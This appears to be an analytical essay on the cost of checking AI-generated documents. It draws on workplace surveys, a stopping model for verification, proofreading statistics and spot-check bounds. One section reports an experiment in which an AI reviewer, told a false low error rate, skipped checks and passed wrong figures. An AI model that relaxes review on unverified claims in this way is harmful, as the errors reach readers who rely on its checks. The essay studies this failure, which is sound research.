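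A specialist may need days or weeks to check a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose, and one wrong line can invalidate it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean, a computer program introduced in 2013, offers a way around this. An author or a model rewrites the proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from the steps before it. Lean's creator, de Moura, writes in *Lean* (2026) that readers have to trust only a small part of the program, and anyone can export a proof and check it independently.

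A reader who has such a proof can skip the argument but still has to read the statement of the theorem. Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, for example one whose definitions leave out the difficult cases. *AI Workslop* (De Fine Licht, 2026) notes that the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, also warns of errors at this stage. But the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so the reader saves most of the work.

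Proofs that software can check save more work as AI produces more mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, each with a proof that Lean could check. Computing for all ten cost roughly $2,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems in mathematics*. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. If a manuscript has no checkable proof code, somebody has to read it line by line. If 400 of them had none and a specialist needed a week for each, one person would take about eight years to read those 400.

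OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*. A sign error is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. It is a typical plausible error because, in a long calculation, the wrong line looks like any other. If the error is in a step of the proof, Lean rejects the code because the next step no longer follows, whereas a human reader has to notice the error. The small number of withdrawals is little reassurance about the other manuscripts, because nobody could have read hundreds of them closely in a day.

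The cargo-bike brief can't come with a proof of this kind, because Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises but not how many bikes people bought in Germany. The analyst can still make each claim easier to check. If the analyst gives the page and table where the growth rate appears, the client doesn't have to search for a source, but still has to open it and compare.

### One brief and fifteen readers

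If each of the 20 claims takes three minutes to check, the analyst could verify the whole brief in an hour. If the analyst instead sends it unchecked to 15 people, and each of them checks every claim alone, they spend 15 hours in total. Ma makes the same point about scientific papers, where every reader who wants to verify a paper has to repeat the work.

The analyst would probably also get more out of an hour of checking than any reader would, because the analyst knows what they asked the model for and may still have the web pages it used, while a reader has only the brief.

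Few readers will check everything, and each may assume that somebody else has. Suppose each of the 15 readers picks two of the 20 claims at random and looks them up, which takes six minutes. Together they spend an hour and a half, longer than the analyst would have needed. The chance that all 15 skip a particular claim is 0.9 to the 15th power, or about 21%, so about four claims would go unchecked, while several others would be checked two or three times. The real result would probably be worse, because readers don't choose at random. Most would look up the surprising figures and skip the ordinary-looking 11%. A reader who found the error would also have to tell the other 14.

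It can still make sense to leave the checking to the readers. If each of the 15 needs only one figure from the brief and checks that one, they spend 45 minutes in total, less than the analyst would have spent on all 20 claims. Repeated checks can also catch errors that the first check missed. The people who compared dictated notes with exact transcripts each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found. But the readers can divide the work sensibly only if they know that the analyst hasn't done it. If they take the analyst's name on the brief as a sign that someone has looked up the figures, they may check nothing, and then the analyst's decision to skip an hour of checking harms whoever acts on the false growth rate.

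When a company's programmers change its software, a colleague normally reviews the new code before the company uses it. De Fine Licht cites a study of online discussions in which many software developers complained that generating code now takes little work while reviewing it takes a lot. In the bleakest case Glyph describes, a programmer generates a feature too large for anyone to understand, and the reviewer, who has other work to do, eventually approves it. The programmer gets promoted if the feature succeeds, but if it fails, people say the reviewer should have been more careful.

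### What the workslop surveys measured

*Workslop* is AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance the task requires. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term, based on a survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States. Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp conducted the survey. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has an interest in the finding that workplaces have a problem with how people use AI.

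*Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) gives the wording of the main survey question, which covered work that respondents believed was AI-generated and that looked complete but was "actually unhelpful, low quality", or seemed to show too little effort by the sender. About 40% had received such work in the previous month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. The article put the cost at $186 per employee per month.

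The $186 figure is hard to interpret. The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale* reports that respondents spent nearly two hours on each incident, but Collins, who saw the questionnaire, says it asked about time spent over the past month. If the two hours covered the whole month, $186 would imply pay of more than $93 an hour.

Collins's more basic objection is that nobody knows what these respondents would have received without AI. Colleagues who send poor AI-generated reports might have sent poor handwritten ones. The survey also covered bad AI-generated work but not good work or the time AI had saved, so it can't show whether AI made the respondents more or less productive overall.

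The same survey has produced two very different figures for how many people send workslop. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reported that 18% of those who used AI at work admitted sending it. Niederhoffer, Robichaux (BetterUp's chief executive) and Hancock (2026) give 53% in *Why People Create AI "Workslop" – and How to Stop It*. The higher figure includes everyone who said at least some of the AI-generated work they sent was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. The lower one is probably based on a stricter cut-off.

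Liebscher, Lee and colleagues (2026), members of the same research group, later surveyed a representative sample of 962 full-time desk workers in the United States. *Workslop* reports that 52.7% had sent some workslop and 38% had received it. Recipients said they spent an average of 3.4 hours a month processing, discussing and revising or redoing it. Averaged over all the workers, including those who received none, that is about 1.3 hours each, or less than 1% of a 160-hour working month. The lost time is real, but it would not destroy a company's productivity.

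These hours cover only the bad work that people noticed. A client who believes the 11% growth rate won't spend time correcting it or report the brief as workslop. The surveys miss the harm from plausible errors and omissions that readers act on, which could outweigh the time lost to obvious rubbish. They may also include some bad human writing that respondents mistook for a model's.

People who use AI also do a lot of repair work themselves. In a survey by Zapier, which sells automation software, business users of AI said they spent about 4.5 hours a week revising or redoing its output, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week fixing "AI workslop"*. That is more than recipients in the representative survey reported per month. Only 2% of Zapier's respondents said they typically didn't need to revise AI output, yet only 1% thought AI made them less productive.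 The two surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest that senders do much of the repair work before anyone else sees the text.

Some readers have responded by checking more. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Report* surveyed 2,078 employed American adults through the research platform Prolific in April 2026. Of these, 77% said they reviewed AI-assisted work more carefully than other work, and nearly half said they had needed to fix a colleague's AI-assisted work. A reader who can't tell which AI-assisted reports someone has verified will spend extra time on all of them, including those from careful senders. Careless senders may damage their reputations. HR Dive reported that in a survey of 1,000 American workers by the résumé company Zety, 74% said that receiving workslop had lowered their trust in the quality of the sender's work.

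## How much do senders check, and why do they stop early?

Surveys give a rough idea of how much senders usually check, but most rely on what people say about their own habits. Companies that sell software for preventing AI errors ran some of the surveys.

### What people say about their own checking

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how they dealt with false answers from ChatGPT. The researchers recruited partly through their own university, IU International University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Of the 187 participants who used such tools, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they verified some and 11% said they verified none. A quarter decided whether to check based on the possible consequences of a mistake, and one of them double-checked facts for university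 essays in particular. Others checked only answers that seemed wrong or strange.

It makes sense for senders to check more carefully when the stakes are higher. If they check only what seems strange, they miss plausible errors such as the 11% growth rate in the cargo-bike brief.

The 38% figure for people who always verify may be too high. Ryser and colleagues counted comparing the output with one's own knowledge as verification, so an expert who only skimmed it could qualify. Some participants who said they always verified also admitted they relied uncritically on the model's summaries. The questions also covered everything people did with ChatGPT, including things they never sent to anyone.

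Other surveys suggest less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. The résumé-building service Resume Now surveyed more than 1,000 employed American adults for its *AI Oversight Gap Report*, and 35% said they reviewed AI output rarely or only occasionally before using it. These figures don't measure the same thing, because a worker who reads every draft once but never opens a source could truthfully tell Resume Now that they always review AI output.

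The best sample comes from a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. According to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and mostly or completely redid only 5%. But a draft that passes a thorough check also stays unchanged, so the 66% includes outputs used by careful senders as well as careless ones.

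### Errors that reached clients and boards

*Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) describes a survey that the software company Macabacus ran among its own users in banking and finance. In the survey, 62% of respondents believed that an AI error had reached a client or a decision-maker inside the firm in the past year. The headline overstates this result, because some of these errors never left the firm and many were only suspected. Of the 62%, 46% answered "probably, but no one noticed", so at most about a third of all respondents can have known of an actual error.

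Macabacus announced the results in *62% of financial services professionals* (2026), which also advertises the company's software for checking financial documents and doesn't give the number of respondents. The survey is still interesting because, according to Randall, 85% of respondents spent half an hour or more checking AI-generated models and content before a client saw them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% spent that long and still believed an error had got through, though a colleague may have been the one who missed it.

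Workiva, which sells software for financial reporting, surveyed executives for *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), and 26% said that internal audits had found AI errors that reached outsiders or board members. We can't infer from this how many documents contain errors, because one error is enough for a large company to count, and a company that never audits its documents won't find any. In the same survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident that AI output is accurate without human review.

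### When another minute of checking stops paying

Nobody can check forever, so a sender who stops before finding every error may have made a reasonable decision. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Lijo, an independent researcher, gives a mathematical model of when to stop. The model measures all losses in minutes of somebody's time.

A draft has probability q of containing a defect, meaning any error that its owner would send back. If there is a defect, the sender finds it within V minutes of checking with probability 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. The formula comes from a 1946 US Navy report on searching, and it implies that senders find the most defects in the first minutes of checking. If κ is 5 minutes, they find 63% of defects within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen.

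A defect costs R minutes to repair if the sender finds it. If the sender misses it, somebody later spends c minutes dealing with the consequences, where c is larger than R. Every defect therefore costs at least R minutes, and missing it adds another c − R. Leaving out the time it takes to request the draft, the expected total is

V + qR + q(c − R) × exp(−V/κ)

One more minute of checking adds a minute to the first term and takes q(c − R)/κ × exp(−V/κ) minutes off the last. When the sender starts, exp(−V/κ) equals 1, so even the first minute is worthwhile only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1, that is, if q is above κ/(c − R). In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so a missed defect loses ten hours. If fewer than 5/590, or 0.85%, of drafts contain a defect, the sender should send them all unchecked.

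When the share of drafts with a defect, q, starts above the threshold, each minute of checking is worth less than the one before, because a defect would probably have turned up already. After V minutes of checking, the share of drafts that still contain a defect is q × exp(−V/κ). The sender should stop when another minute of checking saves only a minute, which happens after κ ln(q/threshold) minutes. By then the share has fallen to the threshold, however high it was at the start.

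A better model can therefore save the sender time without making the text more reliable for readers. Suppose 20% of drafts contain a defect. That is realistic for a text like the cargo-bike brief, because if each of its 20 claims independently has a 1% chance of being false, about 18% of such briefs contain at least one false claim. At the 20% rate, the sender should check each draft for 15.8 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts will go out with a defect. If a new model cuts the rate to 2%, the sender should check for only 4.3 minutes, which is 11.5 minutes less, and 0.85% of drafts will still go out with a defect. Readers benefit only when the rate falls below 0.85% and the sender stops checking altogether.

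Making a draft easier to check does help them. If the sender could find defects in half the time, the threshold would halve, to 0.42%.

### A sender who bears a tenth of the cost

Lijo's sender counts all the time that a missed defect will waste, including other people's, but the analyst with the cargo-bike brief may not count the client's. If the growth rate is wrong, the client may waste days on a bad plan, while the analyst spends an hour on an apology and a corrected page, and only if someone notices the error.

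Lijo doesn't work out the case where the sender bears only 60 of the 600 minutes and ignores the rest, but the same formulas apply. The threshold becomes 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. If 20% of drafts contain a defect, this sender checks for 3.5 minutes instead of 15.8, and 10% of drafts go out with a defect instead of 0.85%. The table compares the two senders as the model improves.

| Drafts with a defect before checking | Checking time, sender bears all 600 minutes | Drafts sent with a defect | Checking time, sender bears 60 minutes | Drafts sent with a defect |
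|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 0.85% | 3.5 min | 10% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | none | 10% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | none | 5% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | none | 2% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

At a defect rate of 20%, stopping early saves the second sender about 8 minutes per draft, after counting the sender's share of the extra defects, while other people lose an average of 49 minutes. Nobody in this example is lazy or misinformed. The sender stops checking when it is best for them to stop, even though that is much too early for the reader.

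Better models help the second sender's readers more than the first sender's. Once fewer than 10% of drafts contain a defect, the second sender no longer checks at all, so readers get the full benefit of any further improvement in the model. They never do better than the first sender's readers, but the gap shrinks from more than nine percentage points to zero.

### The price of trusting a draft too much

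A sender can also stop early because they think the drafts are better than they are. Suppose they believe that defects are m times rarer than they really are. They then check for κ ln m minutes less than they should, and the share of drafts that go out with a defect is m times the threshold. The extra defects amount to (m − 1) times the threshold, and each costs c − R minutes more than if the sender had found it. Since the threshold multiplied by c − R equals κ, the extra defects cost κ(m − 1) minutes per draft on average. After subtracting the checking time saved, the loss is

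κ(m − 1 − ln m)

With κ = 5, a sender who thinks defects are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per draft. The formula applies as long as this sender does some checking, which in Lijo's example requires a true defect rate above 8.5%. A sender who thinks defects are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes, all of it on unnecessary checking. A sender who isn't sure how good a model is should therefore assume it is worse than it seems.

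The loss is easy to overlook because the overconfident sender spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, while the defects cause problems later, often for someone else. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, is satisfied and finishes in six, so a manager who looks only at the hours would praise the second analyst.

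Pressure to be fast makes such praise likely. On one set of professional tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Lijo calculates that if the expert reviews every attempt, even a model that makes no mistakes can't make the work more than about 3.7 times faster. A manager who expects the work to go ten times faster is asking for less review, perhaps without realising it. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026), an article based on a panel discussion with people from industry, also describes pressure on those who have to approve AI output.

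Consultants in one experiment also worked faster and did worse with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly and let some of the consultants use the model. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and only 60% were right. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worth it only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time.

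The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had little consequence for them. Lijo notes that the published data fit both explanations. They are hard to tell apart because, in the model, a sender who bears 60 of the 600 minutes checks for exactly as long as one who bears all 600 but thinks defects are 11.8 times rarer than they are. Information about the AI's true error rate would correct the second sender, but the first may already know the rate and would check more only if errors had worse consequences for them.

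Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, blames overconfidence, but the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The software company WalkMe released the underlying survey of 2,037 working American adults. About 90% felt confident using AI, while only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. These figures don't necessarily show overconfidence, since people can feel confident using a tool because they know it often needs a second attempt.

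### How much depends on the assumptions

Lijo's exact formulas assume that a draft contains at most one defect that matters, that the chance of finding it follows the exponential formula, and that repairing it doesn't introduce another. They also assume that the sender decides in advance on the checking time that minimises expected minutes, given what they believe about the error rate, and reads for all of that time even if they find a defect early.

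The last assumption matters little. If the sender stops checking at the first defect, 0.84% of drafts go out with a defect when 2% had one to begin with, and 0.60% do when 30% had one, so slightly more defects get through with better models. The second assumption matters more. With other detection curves, the optimal checking time no longer follows the logarithm, and the share of missed defects changes with the quality of the model. Over-trust still never leads to more checking or fewer missed defects, whatever the detection curve.

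Checking the cargo-bike brief probably doesn't follow the exponential formula, because the twentieth lookup is as likely to find an error as the first. The analyst has 20 claims to look up at three minutes each. If 20% of briefs contain one false claim, each lookup has a 1% chance of finding it. An analyst who would bear all 600 minutes lost to a missed error saves an average of 5.9 minutes per lookup, so they should look up all 20 claims. An analyst who would bear only 60 minutes saves half a minute per lookup, so they should look up none. Checking is worthwhile only for an analyst who would bear more than 310 minutes. There is no reason to stop halfway through such a list, and a modest change in the analyst's share of the lost time can turn a full check into no check at all.

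The exponential formula is wrong for a skim because it implies that enough time will reveal any defect. A skim misses most plausible errors however long it takes.

People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake, though they don't calculate checking times to the minute. Lijo cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) that found this when people checked an AI's advice. The participants in the German and Swiss study who verified only when it mattered described doing the same.

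### An AI reviewer that believed what it read

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions with an AI reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a smaller Claude model had drafted the briefs. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the second quarter of 2026, nine figures in all. Lijo put one wrong figure into some of the briefs, such as a figure from an earlier period or from another company. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

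When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine figures. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5% it looked up every figure in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it always did. The reviewer apparently did the arithmetic in its instructions and followed the answer. It overlooked the value of even a single lookup, which caught about a third of the inserted errors.

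In the over-trust test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the reviewer knew this, it missed no errors in 40 drafts. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the same 40 drafts, and nine went out with a wrong figure. Counted in the minutes its instructions used, it saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of extra work.

Lijo then repeated the test with a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer wrote that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing, and seven wrong figures got through. In these tests, every review that looked up a line exposing the error also corrected it.

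The test didn't settle the most surprising prediction, that a better drafter would leave the share of missed defects unchanged. Nine lookups covered every figure in the draft, so a full check would miss nothing, and Lijo couldn't see whether the prediction held. The test was also an easy case for a theory about weighing costs, because the reviewer obeyed the prices in its instructions. People have to guess the prices, and nobody tells them the error rate.

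Full checks can be wasted too. The smaller Claude model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison, the reviewer checked every line of 20 of the model's drafts and found nothing to correct. This took 3.2 times as long as letting Sonnet write the briefs alone and cost 2.2 times as much.

### Tools that are usually right

Lijo's model shows the harm of trusting a tool too much, and psychological research helps explain how people come to do so. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that an automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. When the information in front of them was enough to catch the error, they still went wrong about 55% of the time. Psychologists call this *automation bias* or *complacency*, and attribute it to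 people's tendency to trust a system that is usually correct.

Weighing time against risk can't easily explain the pilots' behaviour. Looking at another instrument takes seconds, and an undetected fault could destroy the aircraft, so a pilot who weighed the two would look almost every time. The pilots did know they were in a simulator, which may have made them less careful. But the analyst has less help than they did, because the trade association's figure isn't on the screen next to the model's.

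In a Microsoft Research survey discussed on the software company Atlassian's blog, 319 knowledge workers answered questions about 936 occasions when they had used AI. Similarly, those with more confidence in the AI said they put less critical thought into the task. This is only a correlation between self-reports, and some people may have been right to trust the AI with easy tasks.

Senders may also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for knives in luggage. People missed the object about 7% of the time when half the images contained it, and about 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. Looking through images is different from reading a market brief, but a sender who finds an error in one draft out of fifty has a similarly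 monotonous job.

However, senders can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare without being complacent. In Lijo's model, a sender who weighs all the costs correctly misses 4% of the defects if 20% of drafts contain one, but 42% if only 2% do, because long checks are no longer worth the time. To tell whether its members have become complacent, a team would therefore have to look at how long they check as well as the share of errors they catch.

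Senders also have trouble learning how reliable a model is. By Lijo's calculation, a sender would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind thoroughly, and find no defects, to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of such drafts contain one. After 50 clean drafts, which most people would probably consider an excellent record, the true defect rate could still be almost 6%. The calculation also assumes that the checks catch every defect. An analyst who only skims will count the brief with the wrong growth rate as clean, unless the client finds the error and complains.

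## How far should a skim or a spot check raise a reader's confidence?

Suppose the client knows that the analyst read the cargo-bike brief once, or that the analyst looked up three of its 20 claims and found all three correct. Either check should raise the client's confidence, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how far. The inputs to the three calculations in this section are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for market briefs. The catch rates in the first calculation are close to those in the paediatric emergency trial, where clinicians caught 82% of unsupported additions and 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations.

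### Two people read the same brief

The model's draft has one blatant error, market shares that add up to 130%, and one plausible error, growth of 11% instead of 7%. The analyst's skim has an 80% chance of catching the first and a 25% chance of catching the second, and the analyst corrects whatever they catch. The expected number of errors left is

0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95

The draft started with two errors, so the skim removes slightly more than half of them on average, leaving 0.95. But the share of errors that are plausible rises from half to 79% (0.75/0.95).

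Then the client reads the brief. If the client is as careful as the analyst, and what the client catches doesn't depend on what the analyst caught, the expected number left is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.60

The analyst's reading removed 53% of the errors. The client's equally careful reading removed only 37% of those left, because the analyst had already removed most of the easy ones.

Someone who assumed that every reading removes 53% would expect 0.45 errors to remain, which is too few. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, showed that this underestimate occurs whenever some errors are harder to catch than others, and that it gets worse with each reading. In one of the paper's examples, a reading catches 90% of errors on average. If every error were equally easy to catch, four readings would leave one error in 10,000. With the variation Tierney assumed, they leave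 about 22 in 10,000.

A well-known way to estimate how many errors two proofreaders missed has the same weakness. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes it to the mathematician Pólya. If one reader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* errors are on both lists, the text contains about *ab/c* errors. Suppose two people with the catch rates used above separately skim a long report with 40 blatant and 40 plausible errors. Each finds about 42 errors, and about 28 of those are on both lists. Pólya's rule gives a total of 63, which implies that only 7 errors escaped both readers. In fact 24 did, nearly all of them plausible errors.

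The calculation for the brief also assumes that a blatant error doesn't distract a reader from a plausible one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested this by having AI reviewers check scientific papers with four inserted errors each. The reviewers were 4.9 percentage points less likely to detect an error when the worst of the other three was blatant than when it was merely clear. The difference could easily be due to chance, and human readers may behave differently.

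### When the second reader relaxes

A client leaves all 0.95 errors in place if they trust the analyst's skim and stop looking for mistakes, or if they read attentively but notice only what the analyst noticed. The client's reading may therefore remove between 0 and 0.35 errors, depending on how attentive it is and how independent of the analyst's.

In Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, participants searched images resembling mammograms for a rare letter. People working alone found 40% of the letters. Pairs who searched one after the other, without seeing each other's results, found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected if each person independently found 40%.

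In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable partner. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while people who went first spent 8.9. But when nine letters were unmarked, the second inspectors found about as many of them as people working alone did. Pairs still found almost twice as many as one person.

Other experiments found a larger loss. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it missed, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked at almost all of each board, so the students who worked after the robot apparently looked at some defects without noticing them.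 If the client's chances of catching each error in the brief fell by the same proportion, 0.68 errors would remain.

In the experiment most like reading a brief, Conte and Jacobs (1997) had people check documents. According to Cymek, the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. A client is therefore likely to check a brief less carefully when the analyst has a good record.

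Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine. A review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, cites observations in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of those checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already had information from the first, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. The client is in a similar position to the second nurse, because they start from the analyst's finished page.

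Two readers can also miss the same error without influencing each other. AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams* reports a radiology study in which doctors again missed 196 diagnoses, about 30% of the cases, on later scans. AHRQ PSNet's *Fool me twice* (2014) lists complacency among the causes, but a second radiologist who doesn't know about the first reading will also tend to miss a tumour that is hard to see.

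A reader with different knowledge is more useful. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, but all of them together caught 93. Similarly, a client who sells bicycles may notice things in the brief that the analyst would never question. For an ordinary client, a fair guess is that 0.7 to 0.9 errors remain.

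### Correcting a blunder can hide a bad draft

The first calculation assumed a known number of errors, but the client usually doesn't know how good the model's draft was. An obvious error helps them judge. If the market shares add up to 130%, a sensible client will also distrust the growth rate. If the analyst corrects the shares without mentioning it, the client loses that reason for doubt.

For the second calculation, suppose half of all drafts are unreliable and the rest are reliable. In unreliable drafts, 15% of the claims are plausible errors, and 60% of these drafts contain a visible blunder. In reliable drafts, the figures are 1% and 5%. The client receives a brief with no visible blunder and wants to know how likely it is to be unreliable. By Bayes' rule, this probability is the share of briefs that are unreliable and have no visible blunder, divided by the share that have no visible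 blunder.

If nobody skimmed the briefs, 40% of the unreliable ones and 95% of the reliable ones look clean, so the probability is

(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 30%

Now suppose the senders correct four fifths of the blunders and nothing else. Only 12% of unreliable briefs and 1% of reliable ones still contain a blunder, and the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 47%

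The expected rate of plausible errors in clean-looking briefs rises from 5.1% (roughly 30% of 15% plus 70% of 1%) to 7.6%. In a brief with 20 claims, the expected number of these errors rises from 1.0 to 1.5.

The skim made no brief worse, and the rate of plausible errors across all briefs is 8% with or without it. But without the skim, almost a third of briefs contain a visible blunder, and 14% of the claims in those briefs are plausible errors. The blunders show readers which briefs to avoid, but after the skim most of these briefs look clean.

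*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) measures evidence by the same principle, that a passed check counts for more if a false claim was less likely to pass it. Before the senders make corrections, a reliable draft is 2.4 times as likely to look clean as an unreliable one (0.95/0.40). After corrections, it is only 1.1 times as likely (0.99/0.88). If the senders corrected every blunder, a clean page would be no evidence of reliability, and the client's probability that the draft is reliable would stay at 50%.

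The effect is smaller if the skim also removes plausible errors. If it catches a quarter of them, as in the first calculation, the rate in clean-looking briefs is 5.7%, still above the 5.1% without a skim. If it catches about a third, the two rates are about equal. The effect disappears if blunders are equally common in reliable and unreliable drafts, because a blunder is then no sign that a draft is unreliable. It also disappears if the client wouldn't have noticed the blunders.

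A sender can avoid the effect by discarding a draft when they find a blunder, instead of patching it. The clean-looking briefs that reach the client are then those that looked clean from the start, and 30% of them are unreliable, the same share as when nobody skims. But if the sender asks the model for another draft, the result depends on why the first one was bad. If the model happened to open a poor source, a new draft may well be better. If the model has little information about cargo bikes, the next draft will probably be just as unreliable, and a sender who keeps asking until they see no blunder is selecting for drafts that look clean.

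| What the sender does | Clean-looking briefs that are unreliable | Claims in clean-looking briefs that are plausible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sends every draft unread | 30% | 5.1% |
| Corrects four fifths of the blunders | 47% | 7.6% |
| Discards drafts in which they notice a blunder | 30% | 5.1% |
| Asks for new drafts until they notice no blunder, on subjects where the model is always reliable or always unreliable | 44% | 7.1% |

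All of this assumes that errors are concentrated in some drafts. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos from companies' official filings. A program then checked 77,272 claims in the memos against those filings. Depending on the agent, the filings contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, and 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

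If errors were scattered evenly, about 68% of the memos by Codex, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would have contained one. Only 37% did, and those memos had three on average, so Codex's errors were strongly clustered. For the other three agents, even scattering would have given 43% to 47%, close to the observed 40% to 41%. The calculation's contrast between 15% and 1% is probably too sharp for models like these, so the loss of warning signs would be smaller. The memo data also don't show whether blatant and plausible errors occur together.

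Human reviewers confirmed 94% of a sample of 200 contradictions. But the paper still has placeholders such as "[X1]" where it should give the results of its audit of claims that the program accepted, so we don't know how many errors the program missed.

### Three claims that turn out to be right

In the third calculation, the analyst doesn't skim but looks up some of the claims. Two of the 20 are wrong. If the analyst picks three at random, the chance that they miss both errors is

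18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 = 72%

so they find at least one error 28% of the time. If they check ten claims, they find at least one 76% of the time. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 16 of the 20.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, combine this formula with Bayes' rule to calculate how much a clean spot check should reassure a reader. If the client thinks the brief is equally likely to contain no errors or two errors, three clean checks raise the probability of no errors from 50% to 58%, and ten raise it to 81%.

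Longer texts need more checks. With two errors and five clean checks, Bańka and Chudziak found that the probability was 82% for a text with 10 claims but 53% for one with 80. To keep it at 80% or more, a checker would have to verify 5 of the 10 claims, or 40 of the 80. They confirmed the formulas on sets they assembled from claims already known to be true or false, not on real AI-generated texts.

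Their measure treats all texts with two errors as equally unreliable, whatever their length. That suits a client whose plan needs every claim to be true. But a client who takes one figure at random is better off with a longer text. If two of 80 figures are wrong, the chance of picking a wrong one is 2.5%, compared with 20% if two of 10 are wrong.

Clients seldom know how many errors to expect. A standard formula gives an upper limit without any such assumption. If each claim has the same chance r of being wrong, independently of the others, k checks all come out clean with probability (1 − r)^k. The 95% bound is the value of r that makes this probability 5%:

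1 − 0.05^(1/k)

After three clean checks, the upper bound on the share of the model's claims that are wrong is 63%. If 63% were wrong, three random claims would all be right about one time in twenty. The bound falls to 26% after 10 clean checks and to 14% after 20, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand drew attention to this problem in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For large samples, the bound is close to 3/k, where k is the number of checks, an approximation known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication, but only for more than 30 cases. For three checks, the rule gives a bound of 100%, so the analyst needs the exact formula.

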